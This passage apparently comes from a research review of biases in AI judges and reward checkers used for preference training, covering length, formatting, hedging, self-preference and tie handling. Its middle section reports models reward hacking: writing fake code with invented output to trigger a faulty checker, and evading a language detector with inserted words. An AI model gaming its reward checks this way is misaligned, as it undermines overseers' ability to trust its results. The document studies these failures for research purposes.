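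Robust DPO's correction for random label flips doesn't remove a judge's bias. At the first update, it raises the weight of every pair from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac{1}{2(1-2\epsilon)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the flip rate. This exactly restores the signal lost to the flips, whether that signal favors quality or length. If the judge consistently prefers long answers, robust DPO recovers that preference at full strength.

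Wang and colleagues propose a different loss that doesn't require the exact rate. Writing $\Delta$ for the chosen answer's lead in reward, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed flip rate. They prove that the method still works if $\eta$ is set too high, and even if the true rate varies from pair to pair, provided $\eta$ is at least as high as the highest of those rates.

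However, the proof assumes that one answer in every pair is truly preferred. A near-tie labelled by coin flip has no such answer, so its flip rate is effectively 50%. Setting $\eta$ to 0.5 to cover near-ties makes $a = 1$ and the loss zero on every pair, so the model would learn nothing from the clear pairs either.

### When chance errors fail to cancel

Random label noise averages out only over many comparisons of the same feature, and even a large dataset may have few comparisons for some features. Suppose only 25 pairs compare an answer containing a table with an equally good one without a table. Random labels would typically favor one side by about 60% to 40%, and the model might learn to use or avoid tables without good reason.

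Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) argue in *Sail into the Headwind* that chance labelling errors can cause reward hacking by themselves. A poor answer that rarely appears in the data may win by luck, and training then makes it more likely. Training can also make a model worse if it already favoured a good but rare answer that loses by luck.

The proofs of both results cover DPO and several related methods, using small problems with three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that is worse by a full point still wins 27% of the time. If it appears in only one comparison and happens to win, training can overrate it badly. In one such problem, the trained model has at least about a 10% chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best achievable reward, even though most of the data covers the best answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting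 model doesn't prevent this.

The proposed remedy, POWER-DL, relies more on well-covered answers and adjusts the labels during training to reduce the influence of untrustworthy pairs. It beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of general answer quality. Because the method changes several things at once, we can't tell from these gains how much harm the chance labels had done.

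This is a fair objection to any sharp division between harmless noise and harmful bias. But the harm in the proof comes from pairs with a wide quality gap, where a much worse answer can win by chance. If both answers are equally good, picking either one by chance doesn't lower quality.

Repeated passes over the same pairs don't help either, because the flipped labels stay flipped. DPO also gives these labels more relative weight as the model learns to prefer the better answer. Once that answer leads by 3 in implicit reward, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped one about 0.95. A model that could learn only general features would settle where the gradients from correct and flipped labels balance. A large network can also memorise individual flipped pairs, and extra passes give it more opportunity to do so. Wang and colleagues attribute DPO's tendency to overfit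 noisy labels to this same weighting.

Even if errors are more common on close pairs, they still cancel if they are equally likely in both directions. Methods designed for random noise may not help with errors that depend on a feature of the answers, which don't cancel. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, cites an example from preference-based reinforcement learning. Feature-dependent noise significantly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings, and a method with no explicit noise correction often did better.

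### Random errors against errors a model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. The model wrote four answers to each problem, and a checker gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then made answers that scored above their group's average more likely. Each run lasted 500 steps and used fresh problems throughout.

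The researchers then introduced errors into the checker. A false negative scores a correct answer as 0, and a false positive scores a wrong answer as 1. Some errors were random, and others depended on a trigger, which could be a particular word, a formatting marker that opens a formula, or a wrong result close to the right one. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved on a single attempt.

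| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Random false positives, 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Random false negatives, 20% | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formatting marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
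| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A random false-positive rate of 50% halves the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers rather than eliminating it, because correct answers still earn a reward every time. Flipping 25% of labels at random would also halve it.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that random errors and systematic false negatives delay learning but leave final performance much the same. That is accurate for Qwen but understates the harm to OLMo, which loses 13.5 points with random false negatives at 50%.

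False positives with a trigger did much more harm, because the model could learn to produce the trigger. With the near-miss error, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All four answers to a problem then usually got the same reward, so training had no difference in reward to learn from and performance levelled off. With the "python" trigger, the models learned to write something that looked like code followed by an invented output, and stopped doing the arithmetic.

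The researchers attribute the difference between "Certainly" and "python" to the kind of answer each word usually appears in. They define a trigger's conditional advantage as how much, on average, answers containing it beat their group under a perfect checker. They then trained OLMo on 51 different three-word triggers, one per run. Common triggers caused collapse if they accompanied worse answers and a plateau if they accompanied better ones. Rare triggers that accompanied worse answers mostly died out. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers at the start, and its run ended with a reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and its run ended at 0.89.

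The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how well the models turned out. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right result, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided error presumably teaches the model to overshoot or undershoot consistently.

In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. The models found this hard to exploit, and most runs were only delayed, though some plateaued when the range was wider or close to the models' natural answer length. In a separate test, a trigger worked only some of the time. When "python" worked 80% of the time, it no longer caused complete collapse, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it at all. A judge that moderately favours longer answers may therefore be harder to exploit than a checker that always accepts a keyword.

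False negatives can also change how a model writes, even when its accuracy recovers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic. The checker's bias only delayed the gains in accuracy, but it permanently changed a surface feature of the answers, as a bias about length or formatting might.

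The same broad patterns appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Egashira and colleagues caution that their hand-made errors don't capture the several interacting faults of real checkers.

### How far the pattern extends

Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion from the wider literature, that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They extend Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors to many natural checkers. In one study, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock reasoning phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". In another, researchers planted eight biases in AI judges. Models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never found the other two.

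A systematic error that the model can't exploit behaves more like noise. In one programming study, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs. This raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out problems almost unchanged, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

Random label errors sometimes hurt training in these studies. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. Another group found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of that loss to the training setup's penalty for drifting from the starting model. Flips shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so the model settles closer to where it began, and longer training may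 not recover the lost points. The same should happen in RLHF when flipped labels make a reward model less confident.

A judge's error rate is still useful to a trainer. In one comparison, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made a model worse than when it started, while training with judges that were 92% accurate or more improved it. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

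Most of this evidence concerns answers that are either right or wrong, and Gupta and Joshi largely leave out reward models trained on preferences. In a near-tie, neither answer is wrong, so a biased label isn't a false positive in the same sense. The collapse with "python" happened because the trigger replaced correct arithmetic, whereas choosing the longer of two equally good answers loses no quality on that pair.

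A pairwise judge also has no maximum score like the one that caused the plateaus. Once every answer contained "Certainly", the checker gave them all a reward of 1, which left no training signal. If every answer has headings, a judge that must pick a winner can still choose the longer one, so its bias can keep supplying a training signal.

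## What do AI judges prefer when two answers are equally good?

Yagubyan's judges gave repeatable verdicts on evenly matched answers, so something other than quality was deciding them. To identify it, researchers change one feature of an answer without changing its substance, then count how often the verdict changes too. The results vary a lot between judges. Most prefer formatted text and mark down hedged wording, but some prefer longer text and others shorter. Judges favor their own answers in some experiments but not in others.

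### Length

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on pairs built to differ only in length. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer of about 64 words and an expanded version of about 178 words, meant to elaborate without adding facts. The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. A judge that never declares a tie and scores +0.44 picks the longer answer 72% of the time.

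| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning plus five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to about 0.27 either way, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers under the plain prompt may be due to chance. In 16 of the pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those by actual length.

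The other two columns show that the prompt matters as well as the model. GPT-4o was neutral under the plain prompt but leaned towards longer answers when it had to reason first. The five criteria in the last column included completeness, which may have led the judges to favour extra text.

In a second test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers of about 485 words and cut each to about 182 words. All five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time. They can evidently recognise missing content, so a preference for longer answers will often be correct in ordinary data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which tends to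 grow with length. Soumik's expansions were meant to hold both fixed, while the cuts reduced the information mass.

Newer AI judges often penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They padded one answer and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt twice. Padding the clearer answer changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 for each of the five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older judge, rewarded padding. The prompt told every judge to ignore length. These pairs weren't ties, but a penalty that can outweigh a real advantage in clarity would presumably decide a tie too.

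Longer answers usually contain more than padding, though. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after controlling for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. The study didn't hold content fixed, and longer medical answers probably cover more. Both results would make sense if recent judges reward length that adds content and penalise padding.

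Expert readers seem to care less about length than some AI judges do. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed researchers' votes on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, using a regression to separate the effect of length from those of citations and unique content. When one answer's lead in length grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning the vote fell by 1.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. On the same pairs, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly preferred longer answers, while Skywork-Critic, the only one of the four judges trained as a reward model, showed almost no length preference. Adding an instruction meant to counter length bias left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

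Other people do favour longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues measured a preference in human annotators that corresponds to the longer answer winning about 73% of the time. Researchers who can open the cited papers may be a different audience from the people who label general chat data.

### Formatting

For the same 50 questions, Soumik paired an answer in Markdown (plain-text marks that display as headings, bullets and bold type) with the same content in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The first column of the table gives each judge's bias score, where a positive number means a preference for Markdown. The other columns come from a check on 30 of the pairs, in which two people made the same choice as the judges.

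| | Bias score, all pairs | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | – | 57% | 43% |

Every judge's score was larger for formatting than for answer order, where no score exceeded 0.04. Four of the five judges also preferred formatting at well above the human rate. The exception, GPT-4o, chose Markdown in 57% of the pairs it didn't call ties, the same rate as humans. Llama looks more moderate than the Gemini models only because it declared more ties. When it named a winner, it chose Markdown 96% of the time, and a pipeline that drops ties would keep only those verdicts.

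The human evidence in this comparison is limited. One of the two readers was Soumik, and although the order of the answers was random, the readers could see which one had headings. They chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. Soumik puts the margin of error at 13 percentage points. The top of that range, 70%, is far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% but close to Llama's 73%. The 30 pairs may also exaggerate Llama's preference, since its lead for Markdown was 70 points on them and only 40 over all the pairs.

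Two readers also don't represent people in general. Ferrara and colleagues' annotators favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, again at about 73%. Compared with them, Llama's preference would look ordinary, and GPT-4o would seem to undervalue formatting.

The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the Markdown version of every mathematics answer, whichever version came first. On creative writing their scores fell to +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose, scoring −0.45. Each figure comes from 20 comparisons, but the pattern is what we'd expect from a judge that has learned where headings and lists help a reader and gives them too much weight.

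Asking the judges to reason first weakened the formatting preference, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. It also made Claude more favourable to longer answers, so a prompt that reduces one bias may increase another.

### Confident wording

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that judges' response to confidence is more complicated than their reputation for rewarding it suggests. The researchers took 823 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and had GPT-4o insert either an emphatic phrase such as "very confidently" or a hedge such as "I'm not sure". They measured how often five judges picked the right answer. In the table, the wrong answer always has plain wording.

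| Judge | Right answer plain | Right answer emphatic | Right answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 83.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 67.4% | 46.8% |

All five judges preferred plain wording to emphatic wording, and emphatic wording to hedged wording. Llama-3-8B chose the right answer 89.4% of the time when that answer was emphatic and the wrong one was hedged, and 52.2% of the time when the phrases were swapped.

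Some of the penalty for emphasis may be for clumsy writing. One of the benchmark's examples reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which a careful reader might also mark down.

These pairs have a right answer, so they aren't ties, but converting the drop in accuracy to log-odds gives a rough idea of the effect on a tie. Hedging the right answer lowers the log-odds that GPT-4o picks it by about 0.6. If hedging had the same effect on a tie, the hedged answer would win about 35% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and about 21% with Llama-3-8B. A separate test used pairs closer to a tie. Llama-3-70B compared ordinary answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, that fell to 22.8%.

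Hedges and emphatic wording barely changed how accurately people graded answers, at least when they had a reference answer. Nine annotators graded answers to 100 questions, with three assigned to each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and emphatic wording and 87.0% for hedges. GPT-4o also had a reference answer in the corresponding test, but the share of GPT-4's correct answers it accepted fell from 92.7% to 73.7% when they contained hedges. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of those answers with hedges than without. No one ran the human test on pairs without a reference answer, the usual setup for preference labelling.

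All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 models for the effect of emotional tone rather than confidence, and the direction was similar. They had an answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Their main subjects were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary 2026 judges were also affected, at least as much as the 2024 ones. The researchers caution that tone may not account for the whole effect, because an emotional rewrite can also make an explanation harder to follow.

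Training on labels like these would reward a model for no longer saying when it is unsure, but would do little to reward it for sounding more certain or more excited.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that picks its own answers 60% of the time may be biased, or it may just write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two with a measure they call the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge. Let $\Delta q$ be the lead in quality of the judge's own answer over a rival's, and let $s$ be the bonus that the judge gives to its own text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta q + s)$, and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability $\sigma(\Delta q)$. The DBG score is the average difference over all prompts:

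$$E\big[\sigma(\Delta q + s) - \sigma(\Delta q)\big].$$

Chen and colleagues estimate the first term with the win rate that the judge gives itself, and the second with the win rate that a panel of three other models gives the same answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but the panel gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points and doesn't indicate self-preference. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave itself 50.0% and the panel gave it 45.5%, for a score of +4.5 points. With 500 prompts, differences of two or three points could be chance.

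The panel stands in for true quality, so the score doesn't capture any preference that the panel shares with the judge. When Chen and colleagues compared the panel with human annotators on 100 pairs, the overall win rates were close (66% and 63% for the stronger model), but the individual verdicts matched on only 74.

The smallest judges had by far the largest DBG scores. Qwen2.5-Instruct scored 41.7 points with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points with 14 billion. However, a judge that chooses at random can also get a high score. Suppose the panel prefers a tiny model's answers to a strong rival's 8% of the time. If the tiny model judged by tossing a coin, it would pick its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 with no self-preference. The DBG score is therefore most trustworthy on near-ties, where the coin and the panel would both give 50%.

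Much of the measured preference seems to come from style. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The score then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 without instruction training, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The remaining preference could come from the content of the answers or from random errors by weak judges.

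### Does self-preference survive better controls?

Ansari and colleagues' medical study found self-preference in every judge. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. This keeps answer quality from being mistaken for self-preference. In a list of eight, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

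| Judge | Places gained by own answer | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Rivals ranked below own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
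| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The middle column makes the same comparison with scores instead of ranks, which can mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges gave them, probably because it scored every answer strictly, yet it ranked its own above nearly all competing answers.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, and the other judges ranked that answer about second on average, so its +0.97 is close to the most that a rank-based measure could show. The average of 1.22 is also slightly high. When each judge lifts its own answer by one place, some other answer drops by one, which lowers the ranks that answers get from other judges by about a seventh of a place.

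The effect appeared in the main test even though the authors' names were hidden, and showing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the average gain was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, but positive for every judge at every conversation length.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost no self-preference after applying its controls. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as events and settings. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without reading any model-written text or knowing which model had made each selection. The models' selections still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind one about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

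Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. But some models made selections that nearly every judge scored highly, and some judges gave generous scores in general. Chae and colleagues used a regression to adjust for both. The average bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.18 points with all ten judges included, and 0.003 points without two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Another version of the regression, which kept all ten judges and let the bonus differ by judge, also found no significant average effect. The bonuses in that version varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points, so individual judges may still favour or disfavour their own selections.

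Chae and colleagues take their result as support for the view that most measured self-preference is an artefact. They cite an estimate that almost 90% of it comes from judges' uncertainty about hard questions, where a judge's choice is close to a coin toss.

That estimate is a good reason to distrust older figures, but the experiment doesn't contradict the medical study, because it deliberately removed writing style, the leading candidate explanation for the bias. If judges favour their own text because it reads the way they would write, we'd expect an effect in Ansari and colleagues' answers but none in a list of ready-made items. Chen and colleagues' rewriting test also points to style.

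The medical study is also limited because all the outside judges are AI models and physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers. A model that rates a certain drug as the best first choice will recommend it when writing answers and favor it when judging them. That would raise its own answer's rank even if every answer had the same style. This effect would matter less for near-ties, where the medical content is equally good by assumption.

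Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect when they varied the label on a selection. They told judges that it was either "your own selection" or another language model's, regardless of who had made it. The first label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the second. Ansari and colleagues found no such effect when they revealed the names, perhaps because a model told that an answer came from "GPT-5.6 Sol" doesn't necessarily connect that name with itself. The distinction matters for pipelines in which a model grades its own samples, since the prompt could easily reveal that the samples are its own.

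### Grading against an official answer

In one setting, neither answer length nor model family seemed to matter. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers, one at a time, against a rubric. The rubric contained the official answer where one existed and, for most questions, criteria with fixed levels.

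Lin found no evidence that the judges favoured longer answers or answers from their own model family. Longer answers to a given question did score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but Lin concludes from comparing writers that length didn't cause the higher scores. Finding no bias under a rubric doesn't by itself prove that the rubric removed it.

Lin's other tests suggest that the official answer is the part of a rubric that matters. Removing only the criteria left the judges' reliability unchanged at 0.88, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability to 0.63 and raised the average score by 7% of full marks.

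This may explain why rubrics didn't help in the medical study. Ansari and colleagues gave their judges five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, but no official answers. Self-preference was 1.22 places with the criteria and 1.26 without them. Claude Sonnet 5 took part in both studies and favoured its own answers only in the medical one. Soumik's five criteria were similarly general, and four of the five judges favoured longer answers more strongly when given them.

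Most prompts in preference training have no official answer. Six of Lin's questions were close to this, with no criteria and at most a reference answer. On those questions, the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks, with a standard deviation of about 4% of full marks, compared with at least 22% on the other questions. A pipeline like *Tulu 3*'s, which labels the answer with the highest average score as the winner, would turn even those small differences into preferences.

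### When is a preference a bias?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish systematic bias from error in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. A judge makes an error if it misjudges the quality of an answer, such as by accepting a fluent argument that the square root of 36 is 7. Approving its own mistaken medical advice is therefore an error, whereas a judge that prefers its own phrasing is biased.

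Separating bias from good judgment requires deciding which features are irrelevant to quality, and Ferrara and colleagues proved that these can't be identified from the votes alone. For example, Lukassen and colleagues told their judges to ignore length, so by that standard a penalty for padding is a bias, but a developer who wants concise answers would call it good judgment.

A judge's penalty for hedging is harder to classify as a bias. In the 2024 benchmark, researchers added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges gave no information about correctness and a fair judge would have ignored them. In ordinary text, "I'm not sure" probably accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones, so a judge that can't check the facts may be making a sensible guess when it marks a hedge down. The penalty still does harm in training if the model learns to state its mistakes without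 hedging.

Lukassen and colleagues' decision models picked answers less often when they contained fake references. When the better answer had one, the typical model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41%. Some of the references were implausible, so marking answers down for them may have been reasonable.

The obvious standard for formatting is what readers like, so a judge is biased only to the extent that its preference is stronger than theirs. Soumik's two readers had a preference of about 0.3 in log-odds, compared with about 3.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so nearly all of Gemini's preference would count as bias.

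Gemini's choices may still be defensible, though. Suppose 57% of readers would prefer the Markdown version of every pair. A judge that must name the version most readers would choose should then pick Markdown every time. Each verdict would be correct, but together they would overstate the readers' slight preference, because a win rate of 97% implies a strong preference under a Bradley–Terry model.

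## Do these preferences decide more labels as the quality gap closes?

The evidence that surface features such as length and headings decide more labels as the quality gap shrinks is mostly indirect, because few studies measure the gap independently of the judge. A preference for these features can decide the label on a near-tie only if the judge names a winner, which AI judges usually do even when the prompt allows a tie. On pairs that people call equal, judges that pick a winner choose the longer answer about 69% of the time. Some judges instead decide close pairs by the order of the answers, and randomizing the order turns those verdicts into noise.

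### How often judges call a tie

*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay et al., 2025) compared GPT-4.1 with human voters on 5,103 pairs from Search Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two AI search systems. People called 20.5% of the pairs a tie and rejected both answers as bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% a tie. Its prompt allowed ties and included instructions to ignore length and to call a tie when both answers gave nearly identical information from the same sources.

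Voters picked a winner in 3,475 pairs. GPT-4.1 picked the same winner in 2,298 of these and the other answer in 1,102, which leaves about 75 ties, or 2%. Its other 140 or so ties must be among the roughly 1,600 pairs where voters had no favourite. GPT-4.1 called ties more often on those pairs, but it still picked a winner in about 91% of them.

The human ties seem to reflect some real similarity between the answers. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 break the answers into separate facts and score each answer by how many of those facts it supported. On pairs that people rated as ties, the score differences clustered around zero, although one answer still covered more facts in about two thirds of these pairs, by the researchers' cut-off.

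Standard accuracy figures can hide this problem. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 human comparisons. Excluding pairs that people had tied, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human verdicts. Its Cohen's κ was only 0.51, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but with three equally common labels, correcting 84.9% for chance gives 0.77. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the accuracy figure excludes and κ appears to include.

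### Which answer wins when people see a tie

The most direct evidence on the third link comes from *PRIMEAPE*, whose human tie rates showed how much the closeness of a pair depends on the criterion. Mikhailov and colleagues built its 2,205 pairs from five models' answers to 243 instructions, then had twelve judges compare each pair in both orders. Judges had to pick an answer or declare a tie on each of five criteria, all in a single reply.

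The judges called far fewer ties than people did. On safety in Yoruba, three of them matched the human label only 6% of the time because they almost always chose one answer over the other. When people saw a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of cases, averaged across all five criteria.

| Criterion | Human ties | Judge chose longer, human ties only | Judges' preference for longer, all pairs | Human preference for longer, all pairs |
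|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 42.7% | 69.9% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 65.9% | 65.9% | 59.4% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 69.4% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Safety | 94.6% | 68.5% | 57.2% | 51.0% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 67.8% |

The last two columns adjust for ties, which pulls them towards 50% where ties are common.

The overall-quality row is the relevant one for near-ties, because answers that tie on one criterion often differ overall. Its figure, 69.5%, is close to the average. The judges gave all five verdicts together, so their choices on the other criteria may partly reflect their overall preference.

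When judging overall quality, the judges preferred the longer answer about as often on pairs that people rated as ties (69.5%) as on all pairs (71.0%). Across all pairs, the judges chose the longer answer only 3.2 points more often than people did. On the ties, people preferred neither answer, so the judges were 19.5 points above an even split. A similar preference for length therefore makes the judges disagree with people much more when people see no difference in quality.

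These figures give a rough estimate for the chain of five links. If length decided a fraction $f$ of the verdicts on ties and coin flips decided the rest, the longer answer would win $0.5 + f/2$ of the time. Setting this to 0.695 gives $f = 0.39$. People judged 13.8% of pairs to be ties, so length would decide about 5% of all labels through ties, compared with 18% in the earlier hypothetical example. The share could be higher in preference training, because answers from a single model probably tie more often than answers from five different models. Other surface features, such as formatting, would decide additional labels.

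Even the 69.5% is uncertain. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a colleague reviewed the label, so some "ties" may be differences that the annotator missed. Longer answers also tend to contain more, and a judge might detect a useful addition that a person overlooked. The average gives every language equal weight, although annotators judged overall quality tied in only four Hindi pairs and 67 Urdu pairs. Across languages, the share for all criteria together ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

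### The size of the length difference

Mikhailov and colleagues also split the pairs by the difference in answer length. When the lengths were within 25% of each other, judges chose the longer answer on overall quality 0.2 points less often than people did. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. This split can't show what happens as the quality gap closes, but it suggests that a length bias doesn't matter when two answers are similar enough in length, however close they are in quality.

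Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, at 11.3 points above the human rate when averaged over the criteria. The two exceptions were small models that often failed to give a readable verdict.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and the researchers recommend that developers stop treating length bias as a leading concern under standard pairwise prompts. They didn't separate close pairs from clear ones, so the correlation would understate a bias confined to close pairs. That alone probably doesn't explain so low a figure, though. If verdicts on 14% of pairs followed length as strongly as in *PRIMEAPE*, and verdicts on the rest were unrelated to length, the overall correlation would be around 0.05.

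The MT-Bench result is surprising for another reason. If its annotators liked longer answers as much as the *PRIMEAPE* annotators did, a judge that agreed with them on four fifths of clear pairs should show a positive correlation with length even if it had no length bias. The two sets of pairs may differ in how length relates to quality. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt with built-in reasoning turned off, and they caution against assuming that length bias has gone away in general.

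### Several judges, the same mistakes

A panel of judges may not average out errors on close pairs, because judges tend to make the same ones. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with one another (κ of 0.46) more than they agreed with people (0.28). When one of the five was wrong, the chance that any other given judge was also wrong was 69%, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. Whether two judges came from the same model family made almost no difference to how much they agreed.

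All five judges agreed with each other but not with the human annotator on 8.9% of comparisons, and on 12.8% of comparisons of overall quality. Across all criteria, the judges named a winner where the annotator saw a tie in 57% of these unanimous errors. A pipeline that keeps only unanimous verdicts to screen out doubtful pairs would keep all of these errors.

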